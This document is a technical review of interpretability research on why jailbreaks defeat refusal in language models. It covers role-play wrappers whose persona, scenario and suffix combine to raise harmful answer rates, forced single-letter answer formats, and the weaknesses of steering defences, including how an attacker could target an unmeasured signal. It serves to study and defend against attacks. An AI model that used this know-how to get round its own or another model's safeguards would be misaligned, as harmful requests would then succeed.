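Refusal itself can fail when a competing process suppresses it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On questions that Llama-3.1 8B mostly refused, instructing the model to answer with a single letter reduced the estimated probability of refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The paper attributes this to a fast pathway that selects the answer letter and suppresses refusal. Ablating ten of the attention heads that promote the letter raised the probability of refusal from less than 0.01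 to about 0.05 on a subset of these questions. This supports the explanation, but refusal remained rare, so these heads probably account for only part of the effect. The ablation restored even less refusal in Qwen3 8B.

### Redundancy and backup components

The attack that lowers both signals by a lot is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient alone. Lowering only $a$ to 0.3 or only $b$ to 0.1 would have brought the sum to 0.9. But neither change passes the but-for test, because the model still complies when the researcher reverses only one.

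*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes redundancy as common in neural networks and suggests that researchers may have to search over sets of components. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the sets, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's method for explaining individual jailbreaks, looks for a small set of changes that together restore refusal.

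In the attack that lowers both signals slightly, by contrast, neither change would have been enough alone. Reversing either one restores refusal, so both pass the but-for test. The parts of a role-play prompt may work together in this way. Adding the two effects to calculate each change's share would be a mistake, because each change appears responsible for the whole result.

A related problem is preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another cause would otherwise have produced. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* cites backup components in language models as an example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and made up for some of the loss. The paper discusses whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that normally produces it or to the components that compensate when that layer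 is missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) adds that this compensation is imperfect and noisy, which makes it hard to predict how much ablating a component will understate its importance.

These studies describe components that seem to respond to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups are active before the ablation. Suppose one component adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever the earlier one adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Ablating the earlier component removes both the 4 and the subtraction of 2, so the log-odds fall by only 2. The later component seems to have repaired half of the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

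They tested the idea on true-or-false questions in four models. Instead of deleting the main signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). If a later component switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contribution $E$ approximately followed a straight line,

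$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions they examined, and negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between.

The experiment measured true-or-false answers at a single token, so backups for refusal may work differently. If refusal does have counterweights, an attack that weakens the main refusal signal also weakens the counterweights. The model would then stay closer to refusing than you would expect from the loss of the main signal alone.

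### When a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

The two directions of activation patching can give different results because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence. Let $p$ be the original prompt, $p'$ a comparison prompt, and $M$ a component. Then $Y(p)$ is some score of the output on $p$, and $Y(p, M(p'))$ is the score on $p$ after a researcher replaces the component's activity with its activity on $p'$.

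The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from replacing the component's activity in the original run:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(p) - Y\big(p, M(p')\big).$$

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from inserting the component's original activity into the comparison run:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y\big(p', M(p)\big) - Y(p').$$

The interaction (INT) is the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(p) - Y\big(p', M(p)\big) - Y\big(p, M(p')\big) + Y(p').$$

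Therefore, $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$. If the interaction is zero, the component makes the same difference whether the rest of the model is processing the original prompt or the comparison prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a well-studied task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The comparison prompts contain three different names, so no name repeats. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts and scored the model by how strongly it preferred the correct name to the wrong one. Head 9 in layer 9, written L9H9, helps copy the correct name to the output. Its average effects were

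$$\underbrace{0.294}_{\mathrm{NIE}} = \underbrace{2.575}_{\mathrm{PIE}} + \underbrace{(-2.281)}_{\mathrm{INT}}.$$

Inserting this head's activity into the comparison run therefore helped a lot, while replacing it in the original run did little harm. The head had the largest PIE of all 144 heads but ranked twelfth by NIE. Other heads had almost no PIE and a positive interaction, because they help only when other parts of the model are processing the original prompt.

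A negative interaction might suggest that other heads can do the same job, but it doesn't identify which ones. Three heads that earlier research had labelled as backups for L9H9's group also had negative interactions, yet their effects were about the same whether or not the researchers ablated that group. Another supposed backup had an interaction close to zero, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they ablated the group.

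The combined effect of several components may not equal the sum of their separate effects either. Ablating the 26 heads that make up the known mechanism for this task lowered the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other heads helped when the main mechanism was intact but pushed the model towards the wrong name when it was ablated.

The same definitions apply to the two-signal model. The original prompt is the plain request, the comparison prompt is the jailbreak, the component is signal $a$, and a refusal is scored as 1.

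| What the attack lowers | NIE of $a$ | PIE of $a$ | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, by a lot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, by a little | 0 | 1 | −1 |

NIE measures whether setting $a$ to its value under the attack would stop the model from refusing the plain request, and PIE measures whether resetting $a$ to its original value would make the model refuse the jailbreak. When the attack lowers both signals, the two tests have opposite results.

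Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction has an upper limit:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. Similar prompts therefore tend to give small interactions. In a task about singular and plural verbs, where the two prompts differed by a single word, NIE and PIE ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). For the name task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. A one-line request and a long role-play version of it differ by much more than a word, so interactions could be large in research on jailbreaks.

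Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction rather than looking for a measure free of it. They treat a large interaction as a sign that conclusions about a component depend on the prompt. But if a researcher reports only an average, it is unsafe to infer from a small interaction that the conclusions don't depend on the prompt. For example, if half the jailbreaks in a set lower both signals by a lot and half lower both by a little, the table above gives an interaction of 1 or −1 on every prompt but an average of zero.

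### What a causal claim assumes

Evidence identifies a causal quantity if, under stated assumptions, only one value fits the evidence. The rates of 60% and 10% limit the probability of necessity to a range, and adding monotonicity identifies it as 83%. Claims about a model's internal activity also need assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching. Each can fail when a researcher claims that a jailbreak worked by suppressing the refusal direction:

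- **Circuit completeness.** The components that the researcher studied include every route by which the cause acts. This fails if an attack also lowers a signal that nobody measured.
- **Pathway exclusivity.** The intervention does not activate a route that the model was not using. Steering with a vector many times larger than any natural change makes this hard to defend.
- **Metric sufficiency.** The score measures the behaviour in question. A first-token score fails here when a compliant answer begins with "I".

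Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind causal claims. Five used a measure of success, such as how well a set of components reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without discussing what else the claim requires. An extension to 30 papers also found no such sections, but the people coding those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it cannot show how common the omission is.

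The evidence must also match the kind of claim being made. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes three levels, which are observing a system, intervening on it, and reasoning about what would have happened in a particular case. A fall in cosine similarity with the refusal direction is an observation, and a higher refusal rate under steering is the result of an intervention. The claim that one jailbreak succeeded because it suppressed this direction is at the third level, and supporting it requires restoring the activity along the direction to its value on the plain version of the same request.

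### Whether the route matters for control

A developer who only wants to stop jailbreaks could reply that why an attack succeeded doesn't matter as long as the defence works. Dawid and Musio lend this some support by arguing that decisions require only the probabilities of the outcomes under each option. In the two-signal model, adding 0.7 to $a$ stops all four attacks, whichever signal each one lowered.

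Research on editing facts in language models also suggests that control does not require an accurate explanation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests whether causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates facts within a model, helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. Beyond the effect of layer choice, the tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The best place to change a behaviour may therefore differ from where the model normally produces it.

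This is a good argument for a defence that developers have tested on prompts like those it will be used on. The route matters when the prompts change. An attack that lowers both $a$ and $b$ to 0.1 gives a sum of 0.2, and adding 0.7 raises it only to 0.9, so the defence fails. The defence can also cause over-refusal. A harmless request with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.2$ would go from 0.4 to 1.1, and the model would refuse it. A developer who knew only that steering had stopped the original four attacks could not have predicted either failure. An attacker who learned that the defence adds a fixed amount to $a$ would have good reason to look for an attack that lowers $b$ as well.

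## Whether different attacks share one mechanism

Defending a model along a single internal direction is more promising if most attacks weaken refusal in the same way. Two studies that compared many attack families reached opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) argue that jailbreaks share a common component. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

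### A vector from one attack that stops others

Ball and colleagues applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and ran them on four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type $j$ that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\big(x_j(t) - x_{\text{plain}}(t)\big).$$

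Here $x_j(t)$ is the activation for request $t$ inside jailbreak $j$, taken at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. Subtracting $v_j$ should undo the average change the jailbreak makes.

The researchers tested this on 20 successful jailbreaks of each type. They scaled the vectors to the same length and subtracted each one at every token. Depending on the vector and the model, an average of 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. One of the vectors came from adversarial suffixes that differed from request to request. Subtracting it stopped every jailbreak in the three models where they tried it.

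Adding the vectors instead produced harmful answers to 27% to 93% of plain harmful requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. In the published version, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) suggest that different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

The vectors also resemble one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because each vector is computed by subtracting the average activation of the same plain requests. Suppose that average is $(1, 0, 0)$, one jailbreak moves it to $(0, 1, 0)$, and another moves it to $(0, 0, 1)$. The jailbreak vectors are then $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 because both jailbreaks move away from the same starting point, even though the activations they lead to are orthogonal.

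The steering result is more informative because it shows that moving activations back towards plain requests restores refusal. But as in the two-signal model, successful steering does not identify what made each jailbreak succeed. The random vector is also a weak control, because it does not point back towards plain requests. A better control would be a vector computed in the same way from rewordings that the model still refuses. If subtracting that vector also stopped jailbreaks, the jailbreak vectors could work without containing anything specific to success.

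### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could also detect non-linear patterns.

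When the probes were trained and tested on the same attack methods, their accuracy was at least 70% in every model and over 80% in three. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the models, depending on the type of probe. In Ministral, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, it was 74% to 79%. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit distinct features, but acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

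Accuracy is hard to interpret here. The training data for the main probes were half successes and half failures, but actual success rates were much lower. In Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest method succeeded only 14% of the time. If the test data for an omitted method contained all 300 attempts, as its size suggests, always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. A probe calibrated to a 50% success rate could score poorly simply because its cutoff is wrong.

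A new attack could also make the cutoff wrong by shifting the probe's score by a similar amount on every prompt. The probe might still give higher scores to the attempts that succeed, in which case the attacks could share a feature despite the low accuracy. Measuring how well the probe ranks attempts within each attack method would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether the two results conflict

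Ball and colleagues test whether one intervention is enough to restore refusal after several kinds of attack. Kirch and colleagues test whether the features that predict success in some attacks also predict it in others. These are different questions, so both results can occur in the same model.

Take the two-signal model again, in which the model refuses when $a + b$ exceeds 1. In one attack family, success depends on how far the attack lowers $a$. In another, it depends on $b$. A probe trained on the first family learns to predict success when $a$ is below 0.4:

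| Prompt | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | Actual result | Probe's prediction | After adding 0.7 to $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family, success | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | complies | complies | 1.4, refuses |
| First family, failure | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | refuses | refuses | 2.0, refuses |
| Second family, success | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | complies | refuses | 1.5, refuses |
| Second family, failure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | refuses | refuses | 2.0, refuses |

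The probe is perfect on the first family of attacks but no better than chance on the second, where it misses every successful attack. The same steering intervention stops both. The attacks may therefore work through different mechanisms even though one intervention stops them, and a probe's failure to transfer does not rule out an intervention that works on all of them.

The studies also use different comparisons. A jailbreak vector comes from comparing jailbreaks with plain requests, so it includes everything the attack text changes, whether or not it matters for success. Kirch and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, which removes much of what all the attacks have in common. A component that every jailbreak changes would be prominent in the first comparison but could barely appear in the second.

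Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed to predict which new attacks would succeed, but they could still guide changes to the activations that affected refusal. Without these changes, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Changes guided by one type of non-linear probe lowered this to 4.8% or raised it to 41.0%, depending on the direction. Changes guided by linear probes lowered it to 15.2% or raised it to 27.8%. The experiment did not apply the changes to jailbreaks, so it does not test whether one of them would stop several attack families.

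### Recognising harm without refusing

An attack could make a request look harmless to the model, or leave it recognisably harmful and prevent the refusal that normally follows. Ball and colleagues looked for the first effect. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then averaged the differences in activation to get a harmfulness direction. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the activations' cosine similarity with this direction at the end of the instruction, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B.

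Jailbreaks that caused larger drops in perceived harm were not consistently more successful. Those that surround the request with unrelated writing tasks caused the largest drops but were not the most successful. One role-play jailbreak caused only a small drop in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues therefore suggest that reducing perceived harm may not be the only way to jailbreak a model, and note that this part of their evidence is correlational.

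They may also have partly measured refusal instead of harmfulness. They took their main measurement at the marker that closes the instruction, where activity also reflects the decision to refuse, and adding their direction made models refuse harmless questions. When they computed a different harmfulness direction by averaging over all the tokens in the instruction, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

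Zhao and colleagues measure separate signals for harmfulness, at the last token of the request, and refusal, at the last token of the template. Steering along their harmfulness direction could make a model classify a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing that classification. They found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its internal classification of harm.

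If this is right, the common account needs only a small correction for such attacks, because activity along the refusal direction does fall. But a monitor that measures harmfulness at the request could still detect these attacks.

### Where the signal weakens in role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examine this separation in one attack family. They wrote four wrappers, texts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The settings were an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, with and without the wrappers. Average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the wrappers and from 0% to 10.4% with them.

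The researchers also wrote a benign counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic and form but without the harmful goal. The difference between the average harmful and average benign activation gives a contrast. If $r$ is this contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ is the contrast for the same requests inside a wrapper, they measure how much of the original signal remains as

$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\mathsf T}r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

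If $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.2, 0.3)$, then $\rho = 0.1$, so 10% of the original signal remains along its original direction. They computed this separately at the request and at the template tokens that begin the answer. They also separated the requests on which the wrapper ended a refusal from those that the model still refused. The AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, were:

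| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Answer start, refusal lost | Answer start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Most of the harm signal therefore remains at the request whether or not the attack works. Much less remains at the start of the answer, and even less when refusal fails. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where the values at the request were 0.79 to 0.85 when refusal was lost. At the start of the answer, they were 0.17 to 0.25 when refusal was lost and 0.35 to 0.40 when it was kept. Qwen3 refused none of the wrapped requests, so it has no comparison group.

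Some groups of requests that the model still refused were tiny, and one contained only one request. But the difference remained when the researchers used one reference for both groups and left out wrappers with fewer than 20 refusals. They found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and with automatically generated role-play prompts.

Part of the gap between the two positions arises because instructions that come after a request can affect the start of the answer but not the activations at the request. The measurements do not show that a signal failed to travel from one position to the other. They are also averages over groups of requests, not scores for individual prompts.

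The signal also differed between wrappers. Among HarmBench requests that Llama stopped refusing, the signal at the start of the answer was 0.41 with the historical wrapper and 0.15 with the military one. Even within role-play, there may be no single signal level below which refusal fails.

### How the parts of a prompt combine

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into three parts: the persona, the scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task and rules for the answer. They tested all eight combinations, keeping the request and the wording and order of the remaining parts the same. This is called a factorial design, and it shows whether the effect of one part depends on the others. They used 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The averages over Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and the four wrappers were:

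| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Adding the persona to a plain request raised the rate of harmful answers by only 3.7 percentage points, but adding it to the scenario raised the rate by 31.2 points. Adding it when both other parts were present raised the rate by 14.4 points. A researcher who tested each part alone would conclude that none of them matters much.

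The interaction between scenario and suffix is the amount by which their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Without the persona, it is

$$65.8 - 19.3 - 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0$$

percentage points. With the persona present throughout, it is $80.2 - 50.5 - 50.9 + 17.7 = -3.5$. Converting the average rates to log-odds gives interactions of about 1.3 and −0.2, so the change is not just a result of using percentages. With Qwen3 included, the researchers report interactions of 35.0 and −9.2 points.

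These figures rely on a language model to label which answers were harmful, and it marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. If all the uncertain labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either interaction could change sign. The large effects of adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, would shrink but remain positive.

The table also shows why refusal and harmful compliance need separate scores. The refusal rate is almost the same for the persona with the scenario as for the scenario with the suffix, but the rate of harmful answers is 15 points higher for the second combination. Some answers that are not refusals are off-topic or too vague to help.

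### Shifting by an average and replacing a request's own activity

To test whether the activations at the answer start affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them in two ways. The first is a form of steering that adds the average difference between prompts without and with one part of the wrapper:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{without}} - \mu_{\text{with}}).$$

The first method applies the same shift to every prompt. The second, activation patching, copies in activations from the same request with part of the wrapper removed, so each request receives its own change, which can differ from the average in size and direction.

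The researchers tested the average shift on 258 AdvBench requests with two of the wrappers. Each prompt contained both the scenario and the suffix, and the researchers designed each shift to remove the effect of one of them. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Part removed by the shift | Persona in prompt | Llama-3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
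| Scenario | no | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | yes | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Suffix | no | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Suffix | yes | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |

The shifts mostly worked without the persona but had little effect in several cases with it. These figures are averages of widely differing results. The −33.1 for Gemma includes a fall of 72.5 points with the security-exercise wrapper and a rise of 11.2 points with the military one, in the same layer and at the same strength.

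In an earlier exploratory test, the researchers also added the signal missing at the answer start. In Qwen3, adding it at the best layer raised refusal by 99.2 points for the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 points for the military wrapper. They tried only one strength in that model, so another might have worked for the military wrapper.

The average shifts were stronger than the changes they were meant to reverse, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 4. Removing the scenario in this way, without the persona, also raised refusal of the benign counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

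For the second method, the researchers replaced whole activations in Llama to choose layers, then replaced the outputs of individual components within those layers. For requests in the security-exercise wrapper, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from the same request without the scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points and raised refusal of benign requests by only 0.4 points. With the same wrapper, an average shift in layer 13 reduced harmful answers by 70.9 points but raised refusal of benign requests by 67.1 points.

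This difference makes sense because the average shift comes entirely from harmful requests. Applying it to a benign request adds activity associated with refusing something harmful. Replacement uses the benign request's own activity, taken from a prompt the model would normally answer, so there is little reason to expect a refusal.

The comparison is not exact, because the replacement changes a few components while the shift changes the whole activation. A layer-12 shift reduced harmful answers by less, 24.8 points, and also raised benign refusal by only 0.4 points. The replacement also does not necessarily preserve useful answers. Before any edit, only 14.3% of answers to the benign requests in this test were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

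### The components behind role-play

The replacement experiments partly describe the circuit, the set of components that together produce the behaviour. The two parts of the attack, the scenario and the suffix, had their strongest measured effects in different layers. For the scenario, the strongest effect came from the three heads in layer 15. For the suffix, replacing an MLP output in layer 10 reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 reduced them by 29.5.

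Earlier stages of the research had used at least 230 of the 258 test requests, so these results are less independent than results from new requests would be. Random groups of heads did not reproduce the reductions unless they included one of the selected heads.

The effects were much smaller in the other direction. Inserting the scenario heads' outputs into prompts without a scenario raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, compared with the reduction of 56.2. For the suffix heads, the increase was 1.2 points and the reduction was 29.5. These heads can be important to a successful attack without being able to cause one in a different context.

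To explain what the components do, the researchers then tested whether the scenario heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt had large effects, but some swaps between different wordings of the analysis instruction did too. The results therefore did not support that explanation.

They also tested whether the suffix MLP acts through the selected heads in layer 12. On a smaller set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP output alone reduced harmful answers by 40.6 points. The reduction was exactly the same when they held the heads at their original outputs, so the test gives no evidence that the MLP acts through them. Replacing the MLP and head outputs together reduced harmful answers by 53.1 points, less than the sum of their separate effects. The experiments show that these components influence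 the answer, but not what they represent or whether they act by weakening the signal measured at the start of the answer.

### A different case: forced answer formats

Changing the answer format can stop a model from refusing, even without a persona or a fictional scenario. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with versions that have no answer options. In Llama-3.1 8B, the instruction to give only a letter was decisive. When the prompt said that the question was multiple-choice but didn't restrict the answer to a letter, the estimated probability of refusal was still between 0.34 and 0.52.

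The paper tracks the model's likely next token from layer to layer by translating intermediate activations into predictions. Without answer options, refusal gradually becomes more likely from about layer 11. With the multiple-choice format, the correct letter becomes likely between layers 15 and 18, and refusal stays unlikely throughout. This fits the paper's explanation that a fast pathway for choosing a letter suppresses refusal.

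But the timing suggests this pathway cannot be the whole explanation. At layer 11, questions that the model mostly refused without answer options had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. Their multiple-choice versions had a similarity of only about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. This difference appears before the model selects a letter, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones. The heads whose ablation restored some refusal are later still, in layers 24 to 31. Something in the format must therefore weaken the refusal signal, or increase activity in other directions, before the letter-choosing heads act.

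The evidence from Qwen3 8B is weaker. The similarities were all close to zero, only 67 questions led to any refusals without answer options, and ablating the letter-choosing heads did not restore refusal. The format instruction had a similar effect in both models, but the proposed mechanism may not be the same.

Role-play, forced answer formats and the adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied all reduce a refusal-related signal near the start of the answer. They seem to do so in different ways. The suffix draws attention away from the request, the role-play wrappers act through several heads and an MLP, and the answer format makes a letter more likely than a refusal. The attacks could therefore share a late step but differ in earlier ones. A direct test would restore activity along the refusal direction in each jailbroken prompt to its level in the plain version of the same request,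 then compare how often refusal returns in each attack family.

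## Finding groups of prompts that respond alike

In the role-play experiments, the same average shift, applied to Gemma at the same layer and strength, reduced harmful answers with one wrapper and increased them with another. Chowdhury and colleagues could see this because they had sorted the prompts by wrapper in advance. Often nobody knows beforehand which features of a prompt matter. Statisticians have developed subgroup discovery methods to search for them in the data. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) describes the effect in a subgroup as a middle ground between one average for everybody and a separate estimate for every combination of features.

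The search starts from a list of candidate effect modifiers, such as language or attack family. The intervention must not be able to change these features, so the researcher measures them before intervening. If a researcher instead grouped prompts by the length of the steered answer, steering would seem to work best on the prompts with short answers simply because refusals are short.

The researcher then measures the effect of the intervention and looks for the feature that best separates prompts with large effects from prompts with small ones. The researcher can repeat this search within each resulting group to divide it further, and finally estimates each group's average effect from prompts that were not used in the search.

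### Causal trees

A widely used version of this procedure is the causal tree, which Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, adapted from the decision trees used for prediction. At each step, the algorithm tries every feature, and every possible cutoff for numerical features such as length. In its simplest form, it chooses the split with the highest value of

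$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L + n_R}\,(\hat\tau_L - \hat\tau_R)^2,$$

where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of prompts in the two groups and $\hat\tau_L$ and $\hat\tau_R$ are their estimated average effects.

Suppose steering makes a model refuse 80 of 200 jailbreaks that it previously answered, an average effect of +0.40. Two candidate splits give these results:

| Split | First group | Second group | Score |
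|---|---|---|---|
| Attack family | role-play: 100 prompts, effect 0.20 | suffix: 100 prompts, effect 0.60 | 8.0 |
| Language | Zulu: 40 prompts, effect 0.10 | English: 160 prompts, effect 0.475 | 4.5 |

The gap between the groups is about the same for both splits, but the language split scores lower because one of its groups is small. The algorithm therefore splits by attack family first, then searches for the next split within the role-play prompts and the suffix prompts separately.

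Athey and Imbens designed the method for data that don't show individual effects, so they estimate each group's effect by comparing its treated and untreated units. Paired runs make the task easier because the researcher knows the effect on every tested prompt and can fit an ordinary regression tree to those effects.

### Separate data for choosing and estimating groups

Trying many splits and keeping the one with the largest difference tends to pick up chance differences. With 20 independent features unrelated to the effect, the probability that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Even when the chosen feature does matter, its estimated difference is likely to be too large, because a feature is more likely to be chosen when chance has inflated its difference.

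Athey and Imbens therefore divide the data into two samples. They use one to build the tree and the other to estimate the effects in its groups, an approach they call honest estimation. Chance patterns in the first sample then have no influence on the estimates from the second. They also change the rule for choosing splits. With two samples of equal size $N$, the honest tree maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat\tau(x_i)^2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{\ell}\left(\frac{S^2_{\text{treated}}(\ell)}{p} + \frac{S^2_{\text{control}}(\ell)}{1-p}\right).$$

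The first term rewards groups with different effects. The second adds up the variance of the outcomes in each group $\ell$, which penalises splits that leave groups too noisy to estimate well. Here $p$ is the share of treated units.

The separation matters most for confidence intervals. Di Francesco (2025), in *Aggregation Trees*, simulated a related method with and without the separation. With separate samples, the intervals contained the true group effect about as often as they should. When the same data served both purposes, they contained it as little as 58% of the time.

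Separation also leaves each step with less data. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared the two approaches using causal forests, which average the predictions of many trees, on about 7,000 datasets that combined real patient features with simulated outcomes. The forests with separate samples predicted individual effects less accurately on 75% of the datasets and needed up to 27% more data to match the other forests. With half the data, the search more often misses the feature that matters. Separation helped only where the variation in effects was hardest to detect, reducing the data needed by about 7%.

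This is a good argument against separating the samples by default when the goal is to predict the effect on each unit. It is weaker when the goal is to report that steering works worse on role-play than on suffixes, and Hou and Fernández-Loría still see a case for separation when the goal is a confidence interval or a hypothesis test. Data is also easier to get here than in medicine, because a researcher can usually run more prompts.

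In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) criticize the trees themselves. When the true effect is the same for everybody, there are no groups to find, but they prove that the standard splitting rules still often cut off a tiny group at the edge of a feature's range. The error in the worst-estimated group can then shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, even while the average error across all units becomes small. Separating the samples barely helps, because the second sample also has very few units in the tiny group.

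Suppose steering stops half of 1,000 jailbreaks regardless of their length, but happens to stop all five of the longest. A split that separates those five from the rest has a score of about 1.25, five times the average score of a split down the middle when length has no effect. The tree would then estimate an effect of +1.0 for very long prompts, when the true effect is +0.5. Requiring a minimum group size prevents this, but Cattaneo and colleagues point out that it can also hide real differences. Their proof covers continuous numerical features, so among prompt features it is most relevant to those like length. For categories such as language or attack family, a researcher can make sure that each one has enough prompts.

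### Differences in size and differences in sign

Two groups of prompts can differ in how strongly an intervention works or in whether it helps at all. *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025) notes that effects often vary in both ways and that an overall average can hide either. If steering raises refusal by 60 points for suffixes and 20 points for role-play, it is still worth using on both. If it raises refusal by 20 points for one group and lowers it by 20 for another, a developer would want to switch it off for the second.

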